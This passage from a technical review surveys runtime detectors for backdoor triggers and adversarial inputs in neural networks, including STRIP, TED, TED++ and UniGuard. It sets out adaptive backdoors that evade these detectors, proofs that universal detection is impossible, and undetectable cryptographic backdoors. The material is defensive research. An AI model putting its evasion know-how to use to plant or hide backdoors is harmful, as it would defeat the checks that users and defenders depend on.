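| CIFAR-10, plain square | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Traffic signs, plain square | 0.95 | 0.90 |
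| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Here STRIP did well on the attacks that had apparently defeated it, and on CIFAR-10 it did better on them than on the plain square. The two studies used different networks (ResNet-20 and ResNet-18) and may have set STRIP up differently, but neither isolates the cause of the different results. SCALE-UP did worse on the new attacks than on the square in all four comparisons, though only slightly in one.

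Qi and colleagues aimed their attacks at latent separability, so these are not adaptive tests of STRIP, SCALE-UP or TeCo. The same is true of the attack in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024). The attacker controls the training and optimises the trigger and the model together, mainly to make the backdoor reliable and hard to see. The paper's graphs show that STRIP's entropy scores for triggered and clean images had similar distributions on every dataset tested, but they don't give detection rates. Both sets of results are close to what Carlini and Wagner called zero-knowledge tests, because the attackers did not account for these detectors.

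### A detector and an attack that adapt to each other

The most direct test of STRIP's principle comes from robotics. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are networks that turn camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change after each possible action. A controller uses these predictions to choose actions. The attacker supplies the finished world model, and the user builds the controller and tests it on clean data. When the trigger appears, the controller's own planning leads it to the action the attacker chose.

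A controller outputs a movement instead of a label, so Riaño and colleagues had to modify STRIP. Their first version blended each camera image with eight clean ones and checked whether the controller chose similar actions for all the blends. It detected a coloured patch perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but reached only 0.72 when the trigger was noise added across the image. It was slow because the controller ran nine times for every decision.

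They then adapted the test to detect this attack. The backdoor maps every triggered image to the same region of feature space, so the adapted test compares the blends in feature space, before any planning takes place. It reached 1.00 on both triggers with a fraction of the computation.

Finally, they built a backdoor to evade this second test, and the test's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.49. The attacker still took over 96% of the episodes in which the trigger appeared, and the model performed as well as before on clean inputs. Of the results here, this one most closely resembles the history of adversarial-example detectors, because a perfect detector became useless once the attacker knew about it, with almost no measured loss to the attacker.

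However, the order of moves matters. The attacker won the last round because the researchers let the attacker build a new model after seeing the test. If the user had invented the second test after receiving the model, that test would have caught the original backdoor every time.

The adapted backdoor also lacks the property STRIP looks for, because its trigger works on an unaltered image but stops working when a defender blends that image with another. A detector that tests for unusual fragility as well as unusual robustness, as *STEP* does for audio, might catch it. Riaño and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not try printed triggers photographed by a camera, where a fragile trigger might often fail even without a defender. The adaptation may therefore have drawbacks that the simulation didn't measure.

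Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem for a moving robot. A classifier can refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious, but a robot has to do something at every step.

### How TED follows an input through the layers

TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), which some of the same researchers as *TED-LaST* introduced in 2024, makes a weaker assumption than latent separability. Triggered inputs may look normal in any one layer, so long as their path through the layers is unusual. The idea is close to the label-switching test that Jin and colleagues found effective on both adversarial and triggered inputs, but TED records more than a change of label. It works as follows:

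1. The defender runs a set of clean, labelled inputs through the network and stores their activations at every layer.
2. For a new input that the network assigns to class $c$, TED sorts the clean inputs at each layer by their distance from it and notes the position of the first one that belongs to $c$. This is the rank $K_l(x)$ at layer $l$.
3. The ranks form a sequence, $\mathrm{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)]$.
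4. An outlier detector, fitted to the sequences of clean inputs, flags sequences that look unusual.

Suppose the network has four layers and classifies two pictures as speed-limit signs. The first really is one, and its ranks are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so other speed-limit signs are among its closest neighbours from the start. The second is a stop sign with the yellow square. Its neighbours in the early layers are other stop signs, and its ranks might be 40, 25, 9 and 1. Both pictures end up next to speed-limit signs, but the second travelled much further to get there. Mo and colleagues measure this by adding up the changes in rank,

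$$\mathrm{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} |K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)|,$$

which gives 2 for the real speed-limit sign and 39 for the stop sign.

TED caught about 91% of images triggered with the plain square on CIFAR-10 and 99% on traffic signs. Adaptive attacks weakened it but did not defeat it completely. Mo and colleagues attribute the weakness to two design features. TED fits one outlier detector to clean inputs from all classes, so a triggered input can blend in with clean inputs from classes whose normal paths are long. It also gives every layer equal weight, although the difference between triggered and clean inputs may show up in only a few.

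*TED-LaST* fits a separate detector to each class and gives more weight to layers that separate the predicted class clearly from the others. It needs clean inputs with correct labels, 200 per class in these tests. The separation by class appears to matter a great deal: adding clean images from even one unrelated class lowered the AUROC noticeably. Mo and colleagues also made harder attacks by letting one trigger lead to different wrong labels, depending on the original class and the strength of the trigger. The shares of triggered inputs caught, at false-positive rates of about 3% to 8%, were:

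| Backdoor | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 70% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, several target labels (the attack hardest for TED) | 44% | 80% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 96% | 97% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 45% | Nearly 100% |

Le and colleagues also found that TED ranks clean inputs by how near they are but ignores the distances themselves, which is another weakness. Suppose clean speed-limit signs normally lie within a distance of 2 of each other at some layer, and a triggered image lies 10 away from the nearest speed-limit sign and 12 away from everything else. TED gives the triggered image a rank of 1, the most normal value possible, although it is far from every clean image.

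*TED++* therefore estimates how widely clean inputs of each class spread at each layer. A new input that falls outside the spread of its predicted class at a layer receives the worst possible rank there. The detector then describes normal sequences of ranks by a few main directions of variation and flags any sequence that these directions can't reproduce accurately.

Le and colleagues focused mostly on defenders with very little clean data. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUROC of 0.62 against Adap-Blend and 0.86 against Adap-Patch, while *TED++* reached 0.93 and 0.996. On traffic signs, the scores rose from 0.74 to 0.97 against Adap-Blend and from 0.94 to 1.00 against Adap-Patch. Even with 20 images per class, TED reached only 0.76 against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.998 for *TED++*. But *TED++* did worse than TED on an ordinary blended trigger (0.92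 versus 0.99), and it averaged 0.89 over four attacks on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

From these results, Le and colleagues argue that a poisoned input's path always differs from a clean one's, and that nobody has managed to build a backdoor that is perfectly inseparable in feature space. Their evidence shows that Qi and colleagues' attacks leave traces in most layers. It doesn't show that a poisoned input's path always differs, because none of the nine backdoors they tested was designed to evade *TED++*. An attacker can also succeed without perfect inseparability if most triggered inputs score below the detection threshold, and a threshold set high enough to keep false alarms rare leaves a wide range of scores below it.

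### Evasion with five poisoned images

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *The Eminence in Shadow* that an attack can evade detectors it was not designed to evade. The regions between the clusters that a network forms for each class contain few images, and a few mislabelled training images there can move the decision boundary a long way. The attack's trigger moves images into such a region, so the attacker needs to poison only 0.01% of the training data, or five images for CIFAR-10.

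Feng and colleagues tested three runtime detectors. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between activations, and IBD-PSC works like SCALE-UP but scales values inside the network instead of pixels. Both typically caught less than 10% of triggered inputs. SCALE-UP caught considerably more. The researchers dismiss this as a product of its aggressive settings and say the detector would be less useful at lower poisoning rates. Aggressive settings may well cause more false alarms, but the second objection is unconvincing because the share of training images that the attacker poisoned doesn't determine how many triggered inputs arrive later.

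The main tests did not include STRIP, TED or kernel density. Kernel density would be interesting to add because it flags inputs in sparse regions, where this trigger is supposed to send them.

The attack also lowers clean accuracy more than Feng and colleagues claim in their introduction. They put the loss at under half a percentage point, but their results show losses of up to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on TinyImageNet. A buyer who knew how accurate a clean model should be might notice a 7.6-point loss.

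### Is the history repeating?

Carlini and Wagner and their successors attacked twenty detectors of adversarial examples with full knowledge of how each one worked, and they had not designed those detectors. The evidence on triggers is much thinner:

| Defence | Did anyone design an attack against it? | Who ran the test? | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Yes | Outsiders | Training in one study, only data in the other |
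| SCAn, SPECTRE | Yes, against their shared assumption | Outsiders | Only data |
| STRIP | Yes, against a modified version | The researchers who had modified it | Finished weights |
| TED | Yes | Some of its own designers | Only data |
| SCALE-UP, TeCo, IBD-PSC, Beatrix | No | Mostly outsiders | Data or training |
| TED-LaST, TED++ | No | Their own designers | Data or training |

The first two rows cover filters for training data. Outsiders made serious attempts to break these filters, and the result was much the same as for adversarial examples. Each filter relied on an assumption that held for every attack its designers had seen but failed once somebody tried to break it. In the studies in the table, no outsider attacked a runtime trigger detector in its published form with full knowledge of it.

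Qi and colleagues hid backdoors using only poisoned data, without controlling the training. A company that trains its own models therefore seems only partly protected against such backdoors.

If backdoor attackers face harder constraints, evading detection should make their attacks less successful or reduce the model's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it did. In Le and colleagues' tests, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 100% for the plain square. Mo and colleagues' combined attacks succeeded 70% to 84% of the time, and clean accuracy was 4 to 8 points lower than with the square. On traffic signs, the same attacks worked at least 99% of the time in both studies, with almost no loss in accuracy. So the penalty depends on the task, and a 43-class sign classifier seems to be an easy target. Even a trigger that works 70% of the time is dangerous if the attacker can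 try again.

Researchers on both sides have had a stake in the results of their own tests. Five of the six people who wrote *TED-LaST* and two of the five who wrote *TED++* had worked on TED, so their praise of the method is not independent. Feng and colleagues and Gong and colleagues were promoting attacks and had no reason to tune the detectors they beat. The disagreement over STRIP shows how much these interests could matter. Two closely connected teams disagree about whether the same attacks defeat it, so a single catch rate from either deserves little weight.

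Adaptive attacks have largely defeated filters that rely on latent separability, as they did detectors of adversarial examples. STRIP's principle has failed one proper adaptive test. Methods that track an input through the network's layers have held up best so far, but they have also faced the easiest tests.

### An experiment that would settle it

An independent team could test the published versions of STRIP, *STEP*, *TED-LaST* and *TED++*, each set to a 1% false-positive rate. For each detector, three attackers who know fully how it works would build backdoors: one who can only poison data, one who runs the training and one who supplies finished weights. Every backdoor would have to succeed at least 90% of the time and keep clean accuracy within one point of a clean model's. The team would compare the share of triggered inputs each detector catches with the share it catches when attackers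 ignore it, and would repeat the tests on several networks, given the trouble with STRIP. For image models, the team should also print and photograph some of the triggers, so that a fragile trigger counts as a failure.

A second round would change only the order of moves. The attackers would know every detector on the list, but the defender would pick one at random after receiving the data or the model.

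If the data-only attacker brought the catch rates close to 1% in both rounds, trigger detectors would have failed against attackers who know them, as adversarial-example detectors did. If only the attackers with control of training or weights could do this, a company that trains its own models could still rely on runtime detection. If the catch rates collapsed in the first round but held up in the second, the defender's advantage would come from choosing a detector after the attacker has acted.

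## What the proofs about detection say about triggers

Experiments can only test existing detectors and attacks, but a proof can also cover those that nobody has thought of. One such proof may explain why adversarial-example detectors failed, though it is less clear that it applies to triggers.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in distance, if computing time doesn't matter. Most researchers had considered detection easier, since a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly.

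In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
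2. If it refuses, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is correct on every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, because the detector never accepts a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is therefore correct. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find an accepted image, since the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is then within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label is correct too. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

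The converse starts with a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ and builds a detector from it. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the detector accepts an altered image $\hat{x}$ at distance $\epsilon$ from $x$. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so it has the same label as $\hat{x}$, because the detector accepted $\hat{x}$, and the correct label of $x$, because the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The classifier's label for $\hat{x}$ is therefore correct.

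Neither construction is practical, because nobody knows how to do these searches efficiently for a neural network. But the constructions need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. If data is the limit, a claim to detect attacks at some distance deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify them correctly at half that distance.

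### What fourteen detectors implied

Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. By the theorem, such a detector implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best classifier known when Tramèr was writing reached 30% at 1.45. Either the detector contained a huge, unreported advance in robust classification, or the claimed robustness was wrong.

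Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. Several of the 14 have already come up here:

| Detector | Images | Distance | Robust accuracy it implies at half the distance | Best classifier then known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (Euclidean) | 90% | 66% |
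| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per pixel | 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This is a cautious estimate, because one image can count towards two of these errors. The comparison is less fair in that Tramèr read the designers' results as claims about the worst case. Most designers had tested only fixed attacks, and some may not have intended such claims.

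Raghuram and colleagues (2021) made an impossible claim when they reported good results on handwritten digits against adaptive attacks at a distance of up to 8.9. That is further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed that distance could replace a 3 with a real 8.

Passing the comparison is not evidence that a detector is secure. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed even though Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded it completely in 2020.

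Robust classification has improved since then, but not enough to make the boldest claims plausible. The standard CIFAR-10 test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255. A classifier from 2021 reached 66.1% on this test, according to the leaderboard data in *Auto-ART* (2026), and the best one listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.3%. The Mahalanobis score implied 81% at 10/255, a larger change, which would still be a record. For Euclidean distance, the leaderboard only tests changes of up to 0.5, where the 20 listed models average 76%. Miller and colleagues' detector implied about the same accuracy at almost three times that distance.

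In Bunzel's figures, the best classifier labels 93.6% of clean images correctly but withstands attack on only 75.3%. A detector built from it by the converse construction would reject at least the 18% of clean images that it labels correctly but that an attack can change. That false-positive rate is far too high for most uses, even if someone found a fast way to run the search.

The theorem therefore helps explain the poor record of adversarial-example detectors. Detection is equivalent to robust classification, so a low-compute test of a network's activations was unlikely to succeed.

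### Where the proof stops for triggers

One obstacle to extending the theorem is that patch size, meaning the number of adjoining pixels a patch changes, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as Tramèr points out. Suppose an attacker puts a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the top left corner of a 32-by-32-pixel image. The detector rejects the image, and the search finds an acceptable version with a second patch of the same size in the bottom right corner. Each patch changes 16 pixels, but the smallest square that contains both is the whole 1,024-pixel image, which a guarantee for patches of up to 32 pixels doesn't cover.

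A defender could avoid this problem by counting changed pixels wherever they are, since that count does satisfy the triangle inequality. A detector that is robust to any change of 32 pixels would give a classifier that is robust to any change of 16, including the patch. But the detector must then handle scattered changes as well as patches.

Tramèr does not discuss backdoor triggers, but a more basic obstacle can be inferred from the theorem. Its proof needs a detector that rejects *every* nearby image that would get a wrong label, whereas a trigger detector has to catch only images with the trigger of the model in use. Suppose a trigger detector flags every stop sign with the yellow square but accepts ordinary adversarial examples, as a test for unusual stability would tend to do. When it rejects a marked sign, the search might find the same sign without the square, which the model labels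 correctly, or it might find an adversarial example that the detector accepts and the model labels as a speed-limit sign. Because the second outcome is possible, the construction doesn't produce a robust classifier. A perfect trigger detector could therefore exist for a model that has no robustness to adversarial examples.

The detector's task is harder because the defender doesn't know the trigger. The detector has to work for many possible models, each with its own trigger, whereas Tramèr's detector has to withstand every small change to the inputs of one model.

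The difference matters less if an attacker can find new triggers after deployment. Abad and colleagues found small changes to an image that seem to activate an existing backdoor without the original trigger. To stop all such substitute triggers within some distance, a defender has to catch nearly every nearby input that gets the attacker's label, which is close to the task in the theorem. For detectors that only have to catch the planted trigger, the argument from history still generalizes from past cases, without a theorem to support it.

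### One formulation for triggers and OOD inputs

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied backdoors directly. They describe clean data by a distribution $P_0$ and backdoored data by another distribution $P_b$. A variable $J$ records whether the attacker replaced a share $\gamma$ of the training data with samples from $P_b$. A second variable $I$ records whether the input to be checked comes from $P_0$ or $P_b$. Three detection problems then differ only in which combinations can occur and which variable the detector has to report:

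| Task | Model | Input | Detector must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a model | Clean or backdoored | Not relevant | $J$ |
| Detecting triggered inputs | Clean or backdoored | Clean, or triggered if the model is backdoored | $I$ |
| Detecting OOD inputs | Clean | Clean or foreign | $I$ |

Trigger detection and OOD detection both involve determining where an input came from, but in trigger detection the model may contain a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues exclude the case of a clean model and a triggered input as unrealistic.

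They first analyse how well a detector could determine $J$, and define four types by the information available:

- Type 0 has the trained model and a set of clean samples.
- Type 1 has the training data, which may be poisoned, and a set of clean samples.
- Type 2 has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.
- Type 3 has the training data and knows both the clean and the backdoor distribution.

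Each type can do anything the types above it in the list can do. So a proof that detection is impossible even with exact knowledge of clean data also applies to real defenders, who have only a sample of it.

A detector that knows both distributions faces a textbook problem with a known best solution. Its error rate on $N$ training samples is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b).$$

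Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To exclude cases where detection is hopeless for this reason, Pichler and colleagues consider only pairs with a distance of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is small. Backdoored and clean data are then almost completely separate, which ought to make detection easy.

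### Why a universal detector is impossible

A universal detector would have to work for every such pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues proved that none can if the number of possible samples is infinite. Whatever the detector, there is some clean distribution and some backdoor for which it does no better than guessing. Suppose instead that the number of possible samples is a finite $|\mathcal{X}|$, and write $L = -\log(2\alpha)$ for an error rate of $\alpha$. Reaching that error rate requires

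$$N \geq \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}L.$$

For large $|\mathcal{X}|$, this grows with the square root of $\beta|\mathcal{X}|$. To see why, suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker secretly picks one image in a thousand at random and draws backdoored data evenly from those. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored data is then 0.999, but a sample from the secret collection looks just like a sample of clean images until an image repeats. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only once the sample size is near the square root of the collection's size.

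A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, or about $10^{7398}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, Pichler and colleagues calculate the following minimum sizes for the training set:

| Dataset | Training samples needed |
|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | At least $10^{369904}$ |
| ImageNet | At least $10^{181252}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | At least $10^{3697}$ |
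| MNIST | At least $10^{942}$ |
| Adult (census records) | At least $10^{9}$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | At least $10^{5}$ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | At least 10 |

The actual CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. More clean samples wouldn't help, because the bound already applies to a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly. Choosing the detector after the attacker has acted wouldn't help in the example either, since the secret collection is random and doesn't depend on the detector.

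Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when the set of possible samples is very small. With ten possible samples and a tenth of the training data poisoned, their formula guarantees an error rate of 10% once there are about 26,500 training samples.

The impossibility result extends to runtime detection. With infinitely many possible samples, no universal trigger detector can guarantee an error rate below $r$, which is the smaller of the probability that a clean model receives a clean input and the probability that a backdoored model receives a triggered one. If 1% of cases are triggered inputs to backdoored models, and clean inputs to clean models are more common, then $r$ is 1%, which is also the error rate of a detector that accepts every input.

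These numbers are enormous because they come from assuming nothing about the data. Almost all of the $10^{7398}$ possible images look like static, and no camera would produce the evenly spread clean data in the example. Real photographs are far more restricted, and so are the triggers that attackers can use on a road sign. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that designers must make assumptions about the data or the attacker, whether or not they state them, and that a method presented as universal must fail on some backdoor its designers didn't test.

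They illustrate this with a small classification problem and a detector that uses a standard statistical test to check whether the data still have the clean distribution along one chosen direction. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the poisoned points and reverse their labels so that this distribution stays exactly the same. In one run with 150 training samples, about half of them poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved but the test showed no significant change ($p = 0.24$). Tan and Shokri did much the same with real networks, which they trained so that triggered inputs resembled clean ones in feature space.

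Pichler and colleagues also complain that designers test almost all defences only on backdoored models. The designers therefore don't report how often a defence raises a false alarm on a clean model, even though a model in practice is likely to be clean. Testing clean inputs on a backdoored model is no substitute, because a clean model may process them differently. Lelle's small test of STRIP, which included clean models, shows why the omission matters.

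### When OOD detection is learnable

The formulation also connects backdoors to the older question of whether OOD detection is learnable, which Fang, Li and colleagues tried to answer in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call it learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as the amount of data grows. The algorithm must do this in every situation in the family, and one convergence rate must hold for all of them.

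If the family includes every possible situation, OOD detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either normal or foreign, because the best decision about them depends on how common they are among the foreign inputs, and the algorithm has never seen a foreign input. Fang and colleagues proved that even if normal and foreign inputs never overlap, detection is not learnable under fairly mild conditions. The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results to the area under the ROC curve, so judging a detector by that measure doesn't avoid the problem.

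Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. With ordinary fully connected networks and no overlap between normal and foreign inputs, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a guarantee that only takes effect as the data grows helps little when there are $10^{7398}$ possible images. A more useful case is "far" OOD detection, where foreign images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

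*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirmed that a lack of overlap between normal and foreign inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm may use as much data as each situation requires. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. With that allowance, detection does become learnable if normal and foreign inputs always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The algorithm can then accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts a foreign input, and with enough examples it rejects very few normal ones. If the normal inputs also fit within a region of limited size, the same amount of data is enough for every situation.

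Pichler and colleagues connected these results to backdoors by treating a whole training set as a single input. They proved that OOD detection is learnable in this setting exactly when a detector with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows both the clean and the backdoor distributions. In those cases, a defender with enough clean samples gains little from knowing the backdoor in advance.

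Garov and Chaudhuri don't discuss backdoors, but their condition suggests that a guarantee for runtime trigger detection would require triggered inputs to stay a fixed distance away from clean ones. Triggered inputs don't meet this condition in pixel space, because a stop sign with a small square on it is closer to the same sign without the square than to most other stop signs. In feature space, the condition is a strict form of latent separability, so the guarantee would depend on the property that Tan and Shokri, and Qi and colleagues, built backdoors to remove.

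### Undetectable to someone who inspects the model

The best-known impossibility result about backdoors is the one by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that are "undetectable". Their definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a model $h$, with a malicious one, which produces $\tilde{h}$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$,

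$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $n$. In the stronger, white-box version, $A$ receives the complete model. In the black-box version, it can only query the model. In neither version does anyone give $A$ a triggered input, so the definition concerns inspecting the model. A runtime detector has a different task and more evidence.

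A simple construction in the paper shows how hard it can be to find a backdoor without a triggered input. The trainer divides the numbers that make up an input into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The bit specifies whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even, and the backdoor activates if every group matches its bit. With 100 groups, the chance that a given input activates it by accident is below one in $10^{30}$, so ordinary testing will almost certainly not find the backdoor. Yet anyone who knows the bits can activate it by changing the sign of at most one number per group. A defender who found the bits in the network's weights could check every incoming input against them.

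Replacing this checksum with a digital signature stops observers from making their own triggers, even after seeing many triggered inputs. The signature version is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

By contrast, the backdoor that is undetectable in the white-box sense, planted by tampering with random numbers, has a fixed secret vector as its trigger, which the attacker adds to the input. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can recover the secret by subtracting one from the other. A runtime detector normally doesn't have the original, and the proof does not establish whether it could recognise the triggered input without it.

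Goldwasser and colleagues also give a reason to concentrate on inputs. Their defence averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. It assumes that inputs and their true labels are reasonably smooth, but nothing about how the trainer built the model. It also works without detecting the backdoor, so even an undetectable backdoor can be harmless if the defender has a reliable limit on the size of the trigger.

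The same constructions undermine tests of robustness to adversarial examples. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a malicious trainer could produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from them, but in which every input has an adversarial example known to the trainer. So a buyer can't confirm by testing that a classifier is robust. The scores on a leaderboard such as RobustBench are informative only if nobody planted a backdoor in the models.

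### Restricted attackers

Pichler and colleagues proved that for every detector, there is some backdoor that defeats it. This impossibility result is consistent with STRIP's success on patch triggers, because a detector that catches some backdoors can still miss others. STRIP fails on triggers that depend on the rest of the picture, which is the kind of gap the theorem implies.

Each proof also assumes an attacker with more freedom than many real attackers have. In Tramèr's theorem, the attacker may change the input in any way within a certain distance. In Pichler and colleagues' theorem, the clean data and the backdoor may follow almost any pair of distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the model or the random numbers used in training. The obfuscation result for the random-trigger game does cover a detector with access to both the model and the triggered input, but its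 attacker may choose the model's function freely.

Kaneko sorts earlier work by how information about the trigger gets into the model, and finds that in every known cryptographic backdoor it gets in by some route other than the labels of poisoned data. On language models, Kaneko also tested three published attacks that use only those labels. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice. The attackers' models recognised new triggered inputs with average accuracies of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, while defenders who trained on equally many labelled examples reached 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make the trigger rules harder to learn.

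Some defences come with a guarantee against a restricted attacker. Pichler and colleagues mention methods that add noise to obscure a trigger and can certify the result, but only for triggers that are very small in both area and strength. The yellow square is probably too conspicuous to qualify. Against larger triggers, a defender has to rely on experiments, and a detector's success in them is evidence only about attackers similar to those tested.

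## Can one detector serve all three purposes?

One detector might handle the adversarial examples, triggered inputs and OOD inputs that a particular system is likely to receive, though no detector can work for every kind of data and every attacker. Two recent methods come closest. UniGuard has very high reported detection rates for triggered and adversarial inputs at a single false-alarm setting. Functional attribution has been tested on all three kinds of input, but its results on adversarial examples are less consistent.

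### UniGuard treats layers as moments in time

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, argue that adversarial examples and triggered inputs must both leave the path that a clean input takes through the layers, or they could not change the answer. Their detector, UniGuard, follows that path, as TED and NIC do, but treats the layers as successive moments and the activations as a signal that changes over time. It works in four steps:

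1. **Dimension reduction.** The first convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 network outputs 65,536 numbers per image and the last outputs 8,192. UMAP, a compression method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, reduces each layer's output to 400 numbers.
2. **LSTM encoder.** A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type built for sequences, reads the 18 resulting lists in order. Fu and colleagues train it together with a decoder that has to rebuild the lists from a summary of only 60 numbers. They then discard the decoder and keep the summary, $z$.
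3. **Fourier transform.** This rewrites $z$ as a combination of waves and records the strength of each frequency.
4. **One-class detector.** A second network, trained only on clean inputs, learns to place them inside a small sphere. The defender chooses a false-positive rate, which sets the boundary, and the detector flags whatever falls outside.

The Fourier step is hard to justify in theory, because the 60 numbers in $z$ have no natural order and it isn't clear what their frequencies mean. It seems to help in practice, though. Without it, UniGuard caught as many triggered images, but its false-positive rate rose to 3.98% when the preset rate was 1%. The LSTM matters far more. Without it, the catch rate on the hardest backdoor fell from 99% to 1.8%, close to the 1% that flagging images at random would have caught.

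On CIFAR-10, UniGuard caught about 99% of triggered images for each of five backdoors with the false-positive rate preset at 1%. One of these backdoors works only on images from a single class and varies its trigger from image to image. The measured false-positive rate on clean test images was between 0.6% and 1.0%. At the same setting, UniGuard caught at least 96% of adversarial examples from each of seven attacks, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Fu and colleagues report similar results for spoken digits, film reviews and a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph.

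They also tested whether older detectors could do both jobs. At a preset rate of 1%, NIC caught only 38% of images with the plain square trigger from *BadNets*, and TED caught 51.5% of adversarial examples from FGSM.

The NIC figure should be treated with caution because Fu and colleagues couldn't get the original code to work and tested a reimplementation instead. With the rate preset at 5%, it caught 3.5% of the adversarial examples from one attack, fewer than random flagging at that rate would catch. NIC's designers had reported over 90% on every attack they tried. Either their results don't carry over to this network or the reimplementation doesn't work properly.

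The TED figure is too low for practical use, but it is above the 1% that guessing would have caught, so TED apparently measures something that adversarial examples share with triggered inputs. Its results on triggers are harder to explain. Fu and colleagues report that TED caught only 52% of images with a blended trigger at a preset false-positive rate of 5%. A detector with that catch rate and a true false-positive rate of 5% can't have an AUROC above 0.976, because each missed image ranks below at least 5% of the clean ones. But Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for TED on a blended trigger. The two teams trained different models, but a gap this large is another reason not to rely on any single comparison.

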